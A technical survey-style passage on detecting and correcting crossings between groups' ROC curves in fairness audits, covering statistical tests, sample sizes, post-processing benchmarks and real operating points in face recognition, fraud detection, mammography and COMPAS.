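Venkatraman and Begg (1996) designed a test of whether two curves coincide at every operating point. It measures the difference between the curves along their whole length, then repeatedly permutes the ranks of the scores to see how large a difference chance would produce. In their simulations, it detected differences about as well as the AUC test when one curve ran above the other throughout, and much better when the curves crossed. pROC includes both the 1996 version, which compares two diagnostic tests on the same patients, and the version for independent samples that Venkatraman published in 2000.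 An auditor needs the later version because protected groups consist of different people.

Because permutation becomes slow with large samples and many curves, *Nonparametric comparison of ROC curves* (Antoch, Prchal and Sarda, 2010) proposes a different test for independent samples. For each threshold in one group, the test finds the threshold in the other group that gives the same FPR and the one that gives the same TPR. The ROC curves are identical only if these two thresholds are always equal. In the running example, a threshold of 70 in group A has the same FPR as a threshold of 70 in group B but the same TPR as a threshold of 60, so the curves differ there. For a threshold of 55 in group A, the two matching thresholds are equal because the curves cross at that point. The test statistic adds up the squared differences between the two thresholds over the whole range, and a simulation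 that takes a few seconds provides the critical values.

A significant result from any of these whole-curve tests means only that the curves differ somewhere, and one curve could be lower throughout. To establish a crossing, the auditor has to show that one group has a higher TPR than the other at one FPR and a lower TPR at another. pROC can compare TPRs at a fixed specificity (1 − FPR), so a specificity of 0.99 tests the gap at an FPR of 1%. If the auditor fixes both FPRs in advance, each test can use the ordinary 5% level, because the auditor can claim a crossing only if both tests succeed.

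### How much data a strict threshold needs

Comparing groups at a strict threshold takes far more data than comparing their AUCs. By the usual large-sample formulas, a study with about 200 positives and 200 negatives per group has an 80% chance of detecting the AUC gap of 0.074 between C and D. At an FPR of 1%, where C's TPR is 25% and D's is 21%, a study needs about 15,000 positives and 15,000 negatives per group to have the same chance of detecting that C is ahead. Most audits could therefore confirm that the model works better for D overall, but would have almost no chance of discovering that it works worse for D where the fraud team uses it.

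Nearly 90% of the uncertainty in this comparison comes from the negatives, because the curves are so steep at an FPR of 1% that a small error in locating the threshold causes a large error in the TPR. If 5 of 500 negatives score above a threshold, the estimated FPR is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.3% to 2.3%. C and D cross at the upper end of that interval, so a user with 500 negatives can barely tell which side of the crossing they are on. Narrowing the interval to within 0.2 percentage points of 1% takes about 9,500 negatives.

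Estimated ROC curves are noisier for small groups. An estimated curve is a staircase, as *An overview of methods for receiver operating characteristic analysis* (2024) explains, and each negative moves it one step to the right. With 50 negatives, each step is two percentage points wide, so the whole region where C is ahead of D would contain a single step, whose position would depend on one person's score.

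### Checking a suspected crossing

A check on whether a crossing is real should use cases that played no part in training the model, setting its threshold or noticing the crossing, since a crossing tends to look more pronounced in the data that first suggested it. The user starts by plotting one curve per group. Fairlearn's *Plotting ROC curves by sensitive feature* demonstrates a function that does this from the scores, the true outcomes and the group labels. It helps to enlarge the range of FPRs at which the user might operate, which is the part that matters, because a crossing at an FPR of 2% is nearly invisible on a plot of the full range.

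The next step is to bootstrap intervals around the curves in that range. The user resamples with replacement from each group's positives and negatives, redraws the curves each time and records the TPR at each chosen FPR. The interval at each FPR is the middle 95% of the TPRs recorded there. Each interval applies to only one FPR, so the true TPR will quite often fall outside the band somewhere along the whole curve.

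Finally, the user tests the gap at FPRs chosen beforehand by recording the difference between the groups' TPRs in each bootstrap sample. Checking whether the groups' separate intervals overlap is too crude, because they can overlap even when the difference is significant. If the interval for the gap lies entirely within the tolerance ε, the curves are close enough at that FPR and need no correction. If it lies above zero at one FPR and below zero at another, the crossing is real, provided the labels are reliable, and a correction has to work in both directions. If it includes zero and also extends beyond the tolerance, the user cannot tell from the sample which group has the lower TPR. With a one-sided method like FROC, the choice of which curve to lower would then be a guess. At strict thresholds, the most useful remedy is usually to collect more negatives from the smaller group.

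## Benchmark experiments: where crossings appear and how post-processing performs

None of the studies cited here measures how often group ROC curves cross on real data. Researchers have described the curves for a handful of datasets, but rarely in enough detail to locate a crossing. They have gathered much more evidence on how well post-processing performs, but without considering whether the curves cross.

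### What researchers report about group curves

Only Vummintala and colleagues make a general statement about where crossings occur. They trained several classifiers on Adult, comparing men with women, and on COMPAS, comparing Black defendants with all others. They also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They report that for most classifiers the groups' curves did not intersect, or intersected only where the FPR was at most 0.2 or the TPR was at least 0.5. They give no counts and do not name the models whose curves crossed.

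Read literally, this statement excludes almost no crossings. A crossing outside both regions would need an FPR above 0.2 and a TPR below 0.5, and a curve that reaches a TPR of 0.5 by an FPR of 0.2 never passes through such a point. In the running example, A's TPR at an FPR of 0.2 is about 0.57 and B's is 0.50, so the two curves could cross anywhere and still fit the description. Vummintala and colleagues expect no practitioner to work in these regions, but many users would want a TPR of at least 0.5.

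They describe the order of the curves for only one model, a logistic regression on Adult. The women's curve was higher throughout, and the largest gap was 0.08. On CelebA, the two curves were very close from the start. Their COMPAS curves need some caution, because the code printed in the appendix uses the list of training rows to select the test cases. Running it therefore tests the model on the cases it was trained on, and the resulting curves may cross where curves for new cases would not, or fail to cross where they would.

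Hardt and colleagues drew ROC curves by group for 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, dividing borrowers into Asian, Black, Hispanic and white. A positive was someone who did not fall 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. They report that the score classified white borrowers most accurately and mention no crossing. But even if the white group's curve is highest everywhere, the other three could cross below it. Those crossings would matter more for equalized odds, because the lowest curve at each FPR limits the true positive rate for every group.

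Kallus and Zhou plotted group curves for four datasets, averaging each curve over 50 random train-test splits. They do not mention crossings either, but the AUCs of their logistic regressions give a rough idea of how far apart the curves are. The last column combines the standard errors of the two groups.

| Data | Groups | People | AUCs | Gap | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
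| COMPAS | Black, white | 6,167 | 0.737, 0.701 | 0.036 | 0.021 |
| Framingham heart study | Men, women | 4,658 | 0.768, 0.768 | 0.000 | 0.021 |
| German credit | Under 25, 25 and over | 1,000 | 0.726, 0.788 | 0.062 | 0.057 |
| Adult | Black, white | 30,162 | 0.923, 0.898 | 0.025 | 0.008 |

Because their AUCs are equal, the estimated Framingham curves must either cross or run extremely close together. This is weak evidence about the true curves, whose AUCs could easily differ by 0.02 or more. With a second model, a boosted ranking algorithm, the women's AUC was 0.008 higher than the men's. Adult is the only dataset where the gap is more than twice its standard error, and curves can cross at strict thresholds even when their AUCs clearly differ, as groups C and D showed.

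Education researchers often report ABROCA. Borchers lists studies of gender differences in forum-post classification, course-grade prediction when the data drift, and academic performance prediction after a transfer to a new setting. ABROCA alone does not reveal a crossing, but if a study also reports both groups' AUCs, readers can detect a crossing in the estimated curves without a plot by checking whether ABROCA exceeds the AUC gap.

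### Opposing errors in medical imaging

Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*, point out that at one shared threshold, some groups have a high TPR and a high FPR while others have a low TPR and a low FPR. They add that these opposing tendencies can cancel in the AUC. The groups' ROC curves need not cross for this pattern to occur, although the description resembles a crossing.

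Groups with such errors may occupy different points on the same curve. In that case there is nothing to cancel, because a group's AUC does not depend on the threshold.

The disparity measure that Kurian and colleagues use cannot distinguish between the two situations. They divide the lowest group TPR by the highest, do the same for the FPRs, and subtract the average of the two ratios from 1. If every score in B drops by 10 in the running example, a common threshold of 55 gives a disparity of 0.37. Their uncorrected model for detecting glaucoma had a disparity of 0.354, averaged over age, race and sex, so a shift in scores alone could produce one that large.

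Kurian and colleagues reduced the disparity to 0.226 by adding a penalty during training that targets the worst-off group in each batch of images. On 82,282 chest X-rays, the disparity fell from 0.254 to 0.127. The AUC fell by less than 0.01 in both cases. They compared this penalty with five other training methods, but not with group-specific thresholds, which are the easiest remedy if the groups' ROC curves match.

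### How to count crossings

The five census tasks used by Cruz and Hardt would be a good starting point for a systematic count of crossings. The tasks are to predict income, commuting time, public health insurance, changes of address and employment, and each has between 0.6 and 2.3 million records. The published comparisons use accuracy and the largest gap in error rates, neither of which reveals a crossing, but the code is public. Four racial groups give six pairs to compare for each model, so four standard types of model on five tasks would give 120 comparisons.

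For each comparison, the researchers would apply the earlier test for a real crossing to held-out data, at FPRs such as 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. Because running so many tests makes false reversals more likely, each test would need a stricter significance level than the usual 5%. For each crossing, the study should record the FPR and TPR, the area between the curves on each side, and whether the crossing remains after taking the hulls. It should list undecided pairs separately, since otherwise the curves of small groups would seem not to cross merely because there is too little data.

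Computing power is not an obstacle, because the median model took Cruz and Hardt about ten minutes on one processor. Sample size might be a problem, though. They held out a fifth of the 1.6 million income records for testing, so a group with a tenth of the population would have about 32,000 people in the test set. Confirming that C is ahead of D at an FPR of 1% required about 30,000 people per group, half of them positives. A count that included credit scores and medical images would be even more useful, but few such datasets are this large.

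### FROC on Adult, COMPAS and CelebA

Vummintala and colleagues measured how much accuracy FROC loses by varying ε and recording the accuracy at the most accurate threshold. For the logistic regression on Adult, accuracy fell by less than 0.1% at ε = 0.05. Across all their experiments, it fell by at most 2%, while fairness improved by 7–8%. FROC sometimes did better than the baseline methods at small ε, which the researchers attribute to the baselines overshooting the fairness target.

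The Adult result follows almost entirely from arithmetic. Reducing a gap of 0.08 to 0.05 requires lowering the women's TPR by at most 0.03 at any FPR. Women who earn more than $50,000 make up less than 4% of the people in Adult, so this lowers overall accuracy by at most about 0.1 percentage points. Overall accuracy therefore barely reflects the effect on these women, up to 3% of whom lose a correct prediction.

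Choosing the most accurate threshold also conflicts with the idea that nobody works at an FPR below 0.2, because the most accurate threshold for Adult probably lies in that region, which Vummintala and colleagues set aside. About 24% of the people in Adult are positives, so accuracy gives the FPR roughly three times the weight of the TPR. A classifier with an FPR of 0.07 and a TPR of 0.60 would be right about 85% of the time. At an FPR of 0.2, it would have to find practically every high earner to do as well.

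The FROC experiments also measured disparate impact, which compares the shares of each group that receive a positive label. With a 1% drop in accuracy, disparate impact improved by 5–7% on Adult and 3–7% on COMPAS, depending on the model. There was little room for improvement on CelebA. These figures suggest that FROC loses little accuracy when one curve is slightly higher throughout. They do not test the segment that FROC cannot correct. That test would require measuring the largest distance that remains between the groups at any threshold, for a pair of curves known to cross.

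### Post-processing compared with fairness-aware training

Cruz and Hardt ran the largest of these experiments to test whether more elaborate methods improve on simple post-processing. They combined four standard types of model with five methods that build fairness into the data or the training. Including the four standard models on their own, this gave 20 combinations. They trained each combination with 50 random settings, for 1,000 models per task. They ran the five census tasks twice, once with four racial groups and once with only the Black and white groups, and added a medical survey with three groups, for a total of 11,000 models.

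Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons often put post-processing at a disadvantage by requiring it to achieve exact equality while allowing other methods a small gap. The methods also started from models of different quality. To remove this second difference, Cruz and Hardt "unprocessed" every model by dropping the fairness constraint and choosing the thresholds that gave the best accuracy in each group. This showed how good the underlying scores were. They then post-processed only the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy on validation data, using a range of permitted gaps.

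On every task, this single model matched or beat all the others at every permitted gap, within 95% confidence intervals. In three of the five census tasks, the chosen model came from a fairness method. Such methods can evidently help by producing better scores, even if post-processing then equalizes the error rates. Post-processing was also much faster. Solving the linear programme usually took a few seconds, while one of the best-performing training methods took at least ten times as long as ordinary training.

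Some of the tasks left little for post-processing to correct with only two groups. On income, the most accurate model's error rates differed by up to 0.38 among the four racial groups but by at most 0.16 between the Black and white groups. With two groups, the largest gap was below 0.1 in four of the five tasks and below 0.01 in two of them. Cruz and Hardt advise against using those two tasks with two groups as fairness benchmarks.

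### Several fairness criteria at once

In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban trained a small neural network on COMPAS and on ACSIncome, the census income task. They required post-processing to satisfy demographic parity, equal TPRs, equal FPRs and predictive parity together, each within a tolerance of 0.05, and averaged the results over 50 runs.

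| | COMPAS, 2 groups | ACSIncome, 5 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without correction | 68% | 79% |
| Accuracy with all four criteria | 61% | 69% |
| Best accuracy possible with all four, using the test labels | 62% | 69% |
| TPR gap before and after | 0.27, 0.03 | 0.24, 0.05 |
| FPR gap before and after | 0.19, 0.05 | 0.09, 0.03 |

The method came within a point of the best possible accuracy, so given these scores, nearly all of the loss comes from the criteria themselves. Equalized odds accounts for little of it. When Jiang and Dobriban ran the method from *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* with equalized odds as the only criterion, accuracy fell by one point on each dataset, although a TPR gap of 0.09 remained on COMPAS. The predictive parity gap grew from 0.07 to 0.14 on COMPAS and from 0.23 to 0.33 on ACSIncome.

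Jiang and Dobriban also report that their method intervened in only 6% of cases on COMPAS and 3% on ACSIncome. This rate counts the random changes made after the method has already moved each group's thresholds, so it can understate how many people received a different decision from the original model's. On ACSIncome, accuracy fell by ten percentage points, so at least 10% of the labels must have changed.

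In another experiment on ACSIncome, they required equal TPRs, predictive parity and equally reliable negative labels, with a tolerance of 0.10. Accuracy dropped from 78% to 57%, and the FPR gap, which they did not constrain, rose from 0.09 to 0.57. Adding criteria without checking the remaining error rates can therefore move a classifier much further from equalized odds.

### How far the results carry over

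None of these experiments has separate results for crossing and non-crossing curves. For hull-based methods, separating them would probably make little difference to the main finding, because the construction treats both cases alike. However, overall accuracy and the largest gap do not show which group bears the loss, including whether one group had to drop below its own curve or two groups met at a crossing without randomization. Researchers could determine this from the published results if those included each group's curve and final operating point.

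Accuracy is also a narrow goal. It fixes the cost ratio at the number of negatives per positive, but which group has to give up performance at a crossing depends on that ratio. It makes losses look small, too, because even a useless rule gets many cases right. In the running example, with equal numbers of positives and negatives and equal-sized groups, moving both groups from their own best points to the crossing lowers accuracy from 72.5% to 67.5%. Labeling everybody negative gives 50%, so the move loses more than a fifth of the model's improvement over that rule.

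Profit falls by a similar amount in the credit data. Hardt and colleagues considered a lender who breaks even when 82% of borrowers repay, which makes a false positive about 4.6 times as expensive as a false negative. A single threshold for all races kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity kept 92.8%, and equalized odds kept 80.2%.

The range of data is narrow too. Apart from CelebA, all the post-processing tests used tabular personal records, and several used the same datasets. Cruz and Hardt left out COMPAS because other researchers had found biased measurements and leaked labels in it. They also left out German credit because it has only 1,000 records from the 1970s and researchers cannot reliably recover the borrowers' sex from it. FROC's tests and those of Jiang and Dobriban rely partly on COMPAS. The FROC tests also compare only two groups at a time, whereas Cruz and Hardt's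 main experiment has four.

Cruz and Hardt point to Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, who in 2017 constructed specific loss functions and predictors for which post-processing is not the best choice. To see how this can happen, suppose that half of all people are positives, and that 90% of the positives but only 10% of the negatives belong to group P. Everyone else belongs to group Q. A test gives the right answer for 80% of positives and 80% of negatives in both groups.

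The most accurate yes-or-no rule labels everyone in P positive and everyone in Q negative without using the test, and it is right 90% of the time. Post-processing that receives only these labels cannot distinguish between members of the same group, so its accuracy under equalized odds is at most 50%. A model trained under equalized odds could use the test alone and be right 80% of the time, with equal error rates in both groups.

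The failure comes from discarding information before the correction and has nothing to do with crossing curves. If the post-processing step received the probabilities behind the labels, it could recover the test result within each group and would also reach 80%.

Cruz and Hardt found no such failure among their 11,000 models. They suggest that gradient boosting, which produced the best model on every census task, gives scores close to the true probabilities on tabular data. They are less sure about small datasets, where the scores may be further from those probabilities. Their medical survey, with 49,075 records, gave the widest confidence intervals. They did not test images or text. A neural network trained on scans may miss a sign of disease that matters mainly in one group, and adjusting the thresholds cannot add information missing from its scores.

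## Records from practice: the error rates at which real systems operate

Face recognition, fraud detection, cancer screening and criminal risk scores all have published operating points at an FPR of at most 0.2 or a TPR of at least 0.5. Vummintala and colleagues saw group curves cross in these areas, but they defend their one-sided method by claiming that practitioners typically do not work there. The claim has the same wording in the December 2024 preprint and the 2025 AAAI version.

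### The region that the claim leaves over

Read literally, the claim leaves only the points with an FPR above 0.2 and a TPR below 0.5. A user at such a point falsely flags more than a fifth of the negatives and misses more than half of the positives.

Only weak scores have curves that pass through this region, because the TPR must still be below 0.5 at an FPR of 0.2. In the binormal model with equal spreads (*b* = 1), the TPR at that point is Φ(*a* − 0.842), which is below 0.5 when *a* is below 0.842. The AUC is Φ(*a*/√2), so the curve enters the region only if its AUC is below

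Φ(0.842/√2) = Φ(0.595) ≈ 0.724.

This limit varies somewhat with the shape of the curve. The concave curve through (0.2, 0.5) with the largest area runs straight from (0,0) through that point to (0.4, 1), then stays at the top. Its area is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so no concave curve with an AUC of 0.8 or more can enter the region.

Two curves can cross inside the region only if both enter it. In all four of Kallus and Zhou's datasets, their logistic regressions had an AUC above 0.724 for at least one group. Under the equal-spread model, none of these pairs could cross inside the region, so the defense of one-sided correction depends on the error rates at which practitioners operate their systems.

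The inequality signs in Vummintala and colleagues' paper may be a misprint. If so, they meant that the crossings occur where the FPR is at least 0.2 or the TPR is at most 0.5. Practitioners would then work where the FPR is below 0.2 and the TPR is above 0.5, which is sensible for a useful classifier. But the code in their appendix treats FPRs below 0.2 as a special case, which fits the printed version better. They may also have meant only the far ends of the curves, near (0,0) and (1,1), and stated the limits too loosely. Changing "or" to "and" would not help, because it would exclude the top left of the plane, where users want to operate.

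### Face recognition

A face recognition algorithm scores how similar two photographs are. A positive is a pair that shows the same person, so the FPR, also known as the false match rate, is the share of different-person pairs that the system accepts.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms that developers submit. For the false match table in its *FRTE Demographics*, last updated in March 2025, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate of 0.00003. For missed matches, it uses a stricter threshold, with a false match rate of 0.00001. Grother, who works on these tests at NIST, tracks missed matches from 2017 to 2026 at a false match rate of 0.000001.

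Such strictness makes sense when a system searches a large collection, because comparing one face with a million others at a false match rate of 0.00003 would produce about 30 false matches. NIST also points out that a missed match may only mean a second attempt at unlocking a phone, while a false match in a search can put the wrong person on a list for further scrutiny.

These are test settings, and operators seldom publish their own. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to spot alleged shoplifters. US regulators later banned it from doing so for five years, noting higher false positive rates in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities. The account gives no figures for those rates. Still, an FPR of 0.2 would be several thousand times the rate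 at NIST's setting.

The TPR can be very high even at these thresholds. *Does Face Recognition Accuracy Get Better With Age?*, a 2019 comparison of age groups, found that at a false match rate of 0.0001, the ArcFace algorithm recognized 99.89% of same-person pairs among young people and 99.95% among middle-aged and old people. This operating point is in the extreme top left of the ROC plane, with both the very low FPR and the very high TPR at which, according to the claim, nobody works.

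An annex to NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2019) plots missed matches against false matches for each algorithm, at false match rates from 0.000005 to 0.1. It uses 8.2 million police photographs and has separate curves for white, Black and Asian men and women. Each group has about three million different-person comparisons. At a false match rate of 0.00003, these would produce about 90 false matches, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20% if the comparisons are independent. Same-person comparisons are less evenly distributed, with nearly two million for Black men but only 10,995 for Asian women. The annex does not test whether the curves cross, so counting the crossings would be a natural next use of the data.

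The newer table cannot replace these plots. Its false match rates come from good portraits, and its missed-match rates come from airport photographs at a different threshold. A group's two rates therefore don't correspond to the same point on a ROC curve.

In one published pair of estimated ROC curves, the curves must cross. Cavazos, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms*, tested four algorithms on Caucasian and East Asian faces photographed at one university. One algorithm, A2019, had a higher AUC for East Asian faces (0.999886 against 0.999674) but recognized Caucasian faces more accurately at low false match rates. Because the East Asian curve has the larger area, it cannot be lower everywhere, so it must rise above the Caucasian curve at higher false match rates.

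The published figures don't show exactly where the curves cross. The researchers saw little or no difference at false match rates above 0.001, and they name 0.001 and 0.0001 as common settings, so users would work at or to the left of the crossing. A one-sided method that labeled the curves by total area would lower the East Asian curve and leave the Caucasian one unchanged, even though the Caucasian curve is higher at the thresholds in use.

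This is weak evidence about the true curves, because the AUCs differ by only 0.0002 and each part of the test had fewer than 400 people. Also, a crossing found with one collection of photographs may not occur with another. Cavazos and colleagues recount a 2012 study in which Asian faces had a slight advantage on an easy set of images and Caucasian faces had the advantage on a harder one.

### Fraud detection and cancer screening

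Banks often start from a limit on false alarms. In *Turning the Tables* (2022), Jesus, Pombal and colleagues published the Bank Account Fraud datasets, which imitate real applications to open an account at a large bank and count fraudulent applications as positives. They set the threshold to give an FPR of 5%, explaining that clients typically impose this measure because a customer who is wrongly flagged may go elsewhere. *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization* (2020) uses the same 5% for account-opening fraud, and *FairGBM* (2022) also uses TPR at a fixed FPR to evaluate models for this task.

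The FPR limit has to be low because fraud is rare. If 1% of 10,000 applications are fraudulent, an FPR of 5% means 495 false alarms, and there are only 100 frauds to catch. An FPR of 20% would mean 1,980 false alarms.

A common threshold gives the two age groups different FPRs when the overall FPR is 5%. In the base dataset, the best models flagged honest applicants over 50 more than three times as often as younger ones. People over 50 make up about 23% of applicants, so an overall FPR of 5% corresponds to roughly 3% for the younger group and 11% for the older one. Both rates are well within the region the claim excludes.

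Jesus and colleagues report the overall TPR and the ratio of the groups' FPRs. These figures are not enough to determine whether the groups' ROC curves cross, since the older applicants may be further along the same curve. However, the data are public, and the two months reserved for testing should contain a few thousand frauds, which is probably enough to detect a gap of about six percentage points between the groups' TPRs at an FPR of 5%.

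In cancer screening, clinicians accept more false alarms to miss fewer cases. In benchmarks that the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a network of US registries, published in 2017, radiologists who read digital screening mammograms had a sensitivity of 86.9% and a specificity of 88.9%. This puts them at about (0.11, 0.87), which again meets both conditions of the claim. The figures combine all women into one point rather than giving a curve for each group, so they cannot show whether the groups' curves cross.

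### COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Scores of 5 to 7 count as medium risk and 8 to 10 as high. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, journalists obtained the scores of people whom Broward County, Florida, assessed in 2013 and 2014, and checked who was charged with a new crime within two years. A positive here is a person who reoffends.

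| Scores treated as positive | Group | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 (medium or high) | Black | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| 5 to 10 (medium or high) | White | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| 8 to 10 (high only) | Black | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 8 to 10 (high only) | White | 0.05 | 0.21 |

ProPublica gives the rates for the first cut-off but only the FPRs for the second. The TPRs can be calculated from score counts in a reanalysis by Downey (2018). Of the Black defendants, 1,025 scored 8 or more. About 287 of them did not reoffend (16% of the 1,795 non-reoffenders), so about 738 of the 1,901 reoffenders scored 8 or more. The same calculation for white defendants gives about 202 of the 966 reoffenders.

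All four points fall in the area where, on a literal reading of the claim, no practitioners operate. So do all 35 groups by race, sex and age, alone and in combination, for which Downey calculates error rates at the lower cut-off. The records also contradict the claim if it is read as containing a misprint, because every point in the table has an FPR of at least 0.2 or a TPR of at most 0.5. They do not contradict it if it concerns only the far ends of the curves, near (0,0) and (1,1), but then it gives no reason to ignore a crossing anywhere else.

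Broward County used the scores mainly for decisions about release before trial, and the cut-offs are not automatic decision rules. ProPublica treated medium and high scores alike because, according to the developer's guide, supervision agencies take more interest in both than in low scores. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in the data that raised the apparent reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, but the error had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

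Two points per group are too few to show whether the curves cross. The white group has a TPR of 0.52 at an FPR of 0.23. If the Black group's curve is concave, its two known points place its TPR at that FPR between 0.47 and 0.57, so either group could have the higher TPR. Calculating the rates at all ten scores from the public data would show which estimated curve is higher at each FPR.

COMPAS is also a weak enough predictor that its estimated ROC curves enter the region that the claim does not cover. Equal-variance binormal curves through its points for the lower cut-off have AUCs of about 0.69 for Black defendants and 0.71 for white defendants. The curve for Black defendants passes through the region at FPRs between 0.20 and 0.24, and the curve for white defendants does so between 0.20 and 0.22.

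### Knowing the group and being allowed to use it

Even if a crossing is at a useful operating point, the user may not be able to reach it. Vummintala and colleagues state that FROC needs access to the protected attribute during post-processing. The hull construction and the two-sided formula need it too, since each applies a different rule to each group.

A face recognition system usually has no record of a stranger's group. It would have to infer the group from the photograph, and if it inferred wrongly, it would apply the wrong threshold. Cavazos and colleagues add that race is not biologically categorical, so fixed groups poorly describe people of mixed race. A bank knows an applicant's age but often not their race. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders to ask about race or sex, with exceptions such as home loans.

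Even when an employer knows a candidate's group, the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids it to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of employment tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. This rules out group-specific thresholds, whether fixed or randomized, and relabeling scores by group.

An employer can therefore use a crossing only if it occurs at the same cut-off for both groups. If the running example were a hiring test, the version with B's scores 10 points lower would need separate cut-offs of 55 and 45, which the law forbids.

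Credit law is similar for race and sex but more flexible for age. Under Regulation B, a statistically sound scoring system may use age as a predictor, as long as age does not count against applicants aged 62 or over. Lenders may also count age in favor of these applicants. A US bank whose model wrongly flags too many older applicants as likely to default may therefore be able to set a more lenient threshold for them, but a separate threshold by race would be unlawful.

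Leaving group membership out of the model does not solve the problem. *Multiple Attribute Fairness* (2022) describes a fraud model that omits all protected attributes to comply with the US legal rule against disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. A group-specific correction after training would bring the attribute back into the decision. Threshold-invariant training of the kind Chen and Wu propose avoids using the attribute when the decision is made, but the developer still needs group data to train the model.

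### One threshold for everybody

A user who has to choose one threshold for everybody should plot each error rate against the threshold and compare the groups there.

In the running example with B's scores 10 points lower, A has a higher FPR than B at every threshold between 0 and 100. A common threshold therefore satisfies equalized odds only if it labels everybody or nobody positive.

Some shared thresholds are nevertheless much better than others. At a threshold of 40, A is at (0.4, 0.7) and B is at (0.3, 0.7), so the L1 distance is 0.10, compared with 0.30 at a threshold of 55. Apart from thresholds close to the ends of the scale, 40 gives the smallest L1 distance. It also satisfies equal opportunity because the TPRs are equal, although the ROC curves do not cross there.

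*Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (2019) compared four face recognition algorithms on photographs of African-American and Caucasian people. All four had a higher false match rate for African-American faces at the same threshold, so a common threshold cannot equalize both error rates, whichever group has the better ROC curve. For one commercial algorithm, the curves showing each group's rate of missed matches by threshold crossed at about 0.5. The groups had equal TPRs at that threshold but different false match rates, so this was not a crossing of the ROC curves.

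The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* repeats an example from NIST in which the false match rate was 0.025% for Black men and 0.1% for Black women, ten times the rate for white men. An operator could set the common threshold so that even the group with the most false matches stays within a chosen limit. This would protect Black women in the example, but the system would miss more true matches in every group.

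### Thresholds that move

A bank with a fixed limit on false positives still has to move its score threshold when the mix of applicants changes. In the original data behind the Bank Account Fraud datasets, the share of fraudulent applications varied between 0.85% and 1.5% over eight months and was higher in the later months. The limit may also change, for example when fraud losses rise.

If a new limit moves the bank past a point where the curves cross, a correction that keeps lowering the same group's curve would widen the gap. Users who expect such a move need the two-sided formula or a new correction after each change.

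The curves can also move while the threshold stays the same. In one version of the fraud data, Jesus and colleagues made fraud easier to detect in one of two equal-sized age groups for the first six months, then removed this difference. The change imitates fraudsters learning to avoid detection. Models trained on the first six months performed much worse on the last two. A crossing that the bank measured in the first six months could have shifted or disappeared by the last two.

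It is harder to check which group's ROC curve is higher once the system is in use. Jesus and colleagues point out that a bank learns whether an application was honest only if it opens the account. If it rejects every flagged applicant, it cannot tell how many were honest, so it cannot measure either group's FPR at its current threshold. The bank could accept a small random sample of flagged applicants from each group and record which of them commit fraud. It would lose some money to fraud, but it could then see which group's curve is higher at the threshold it uses.
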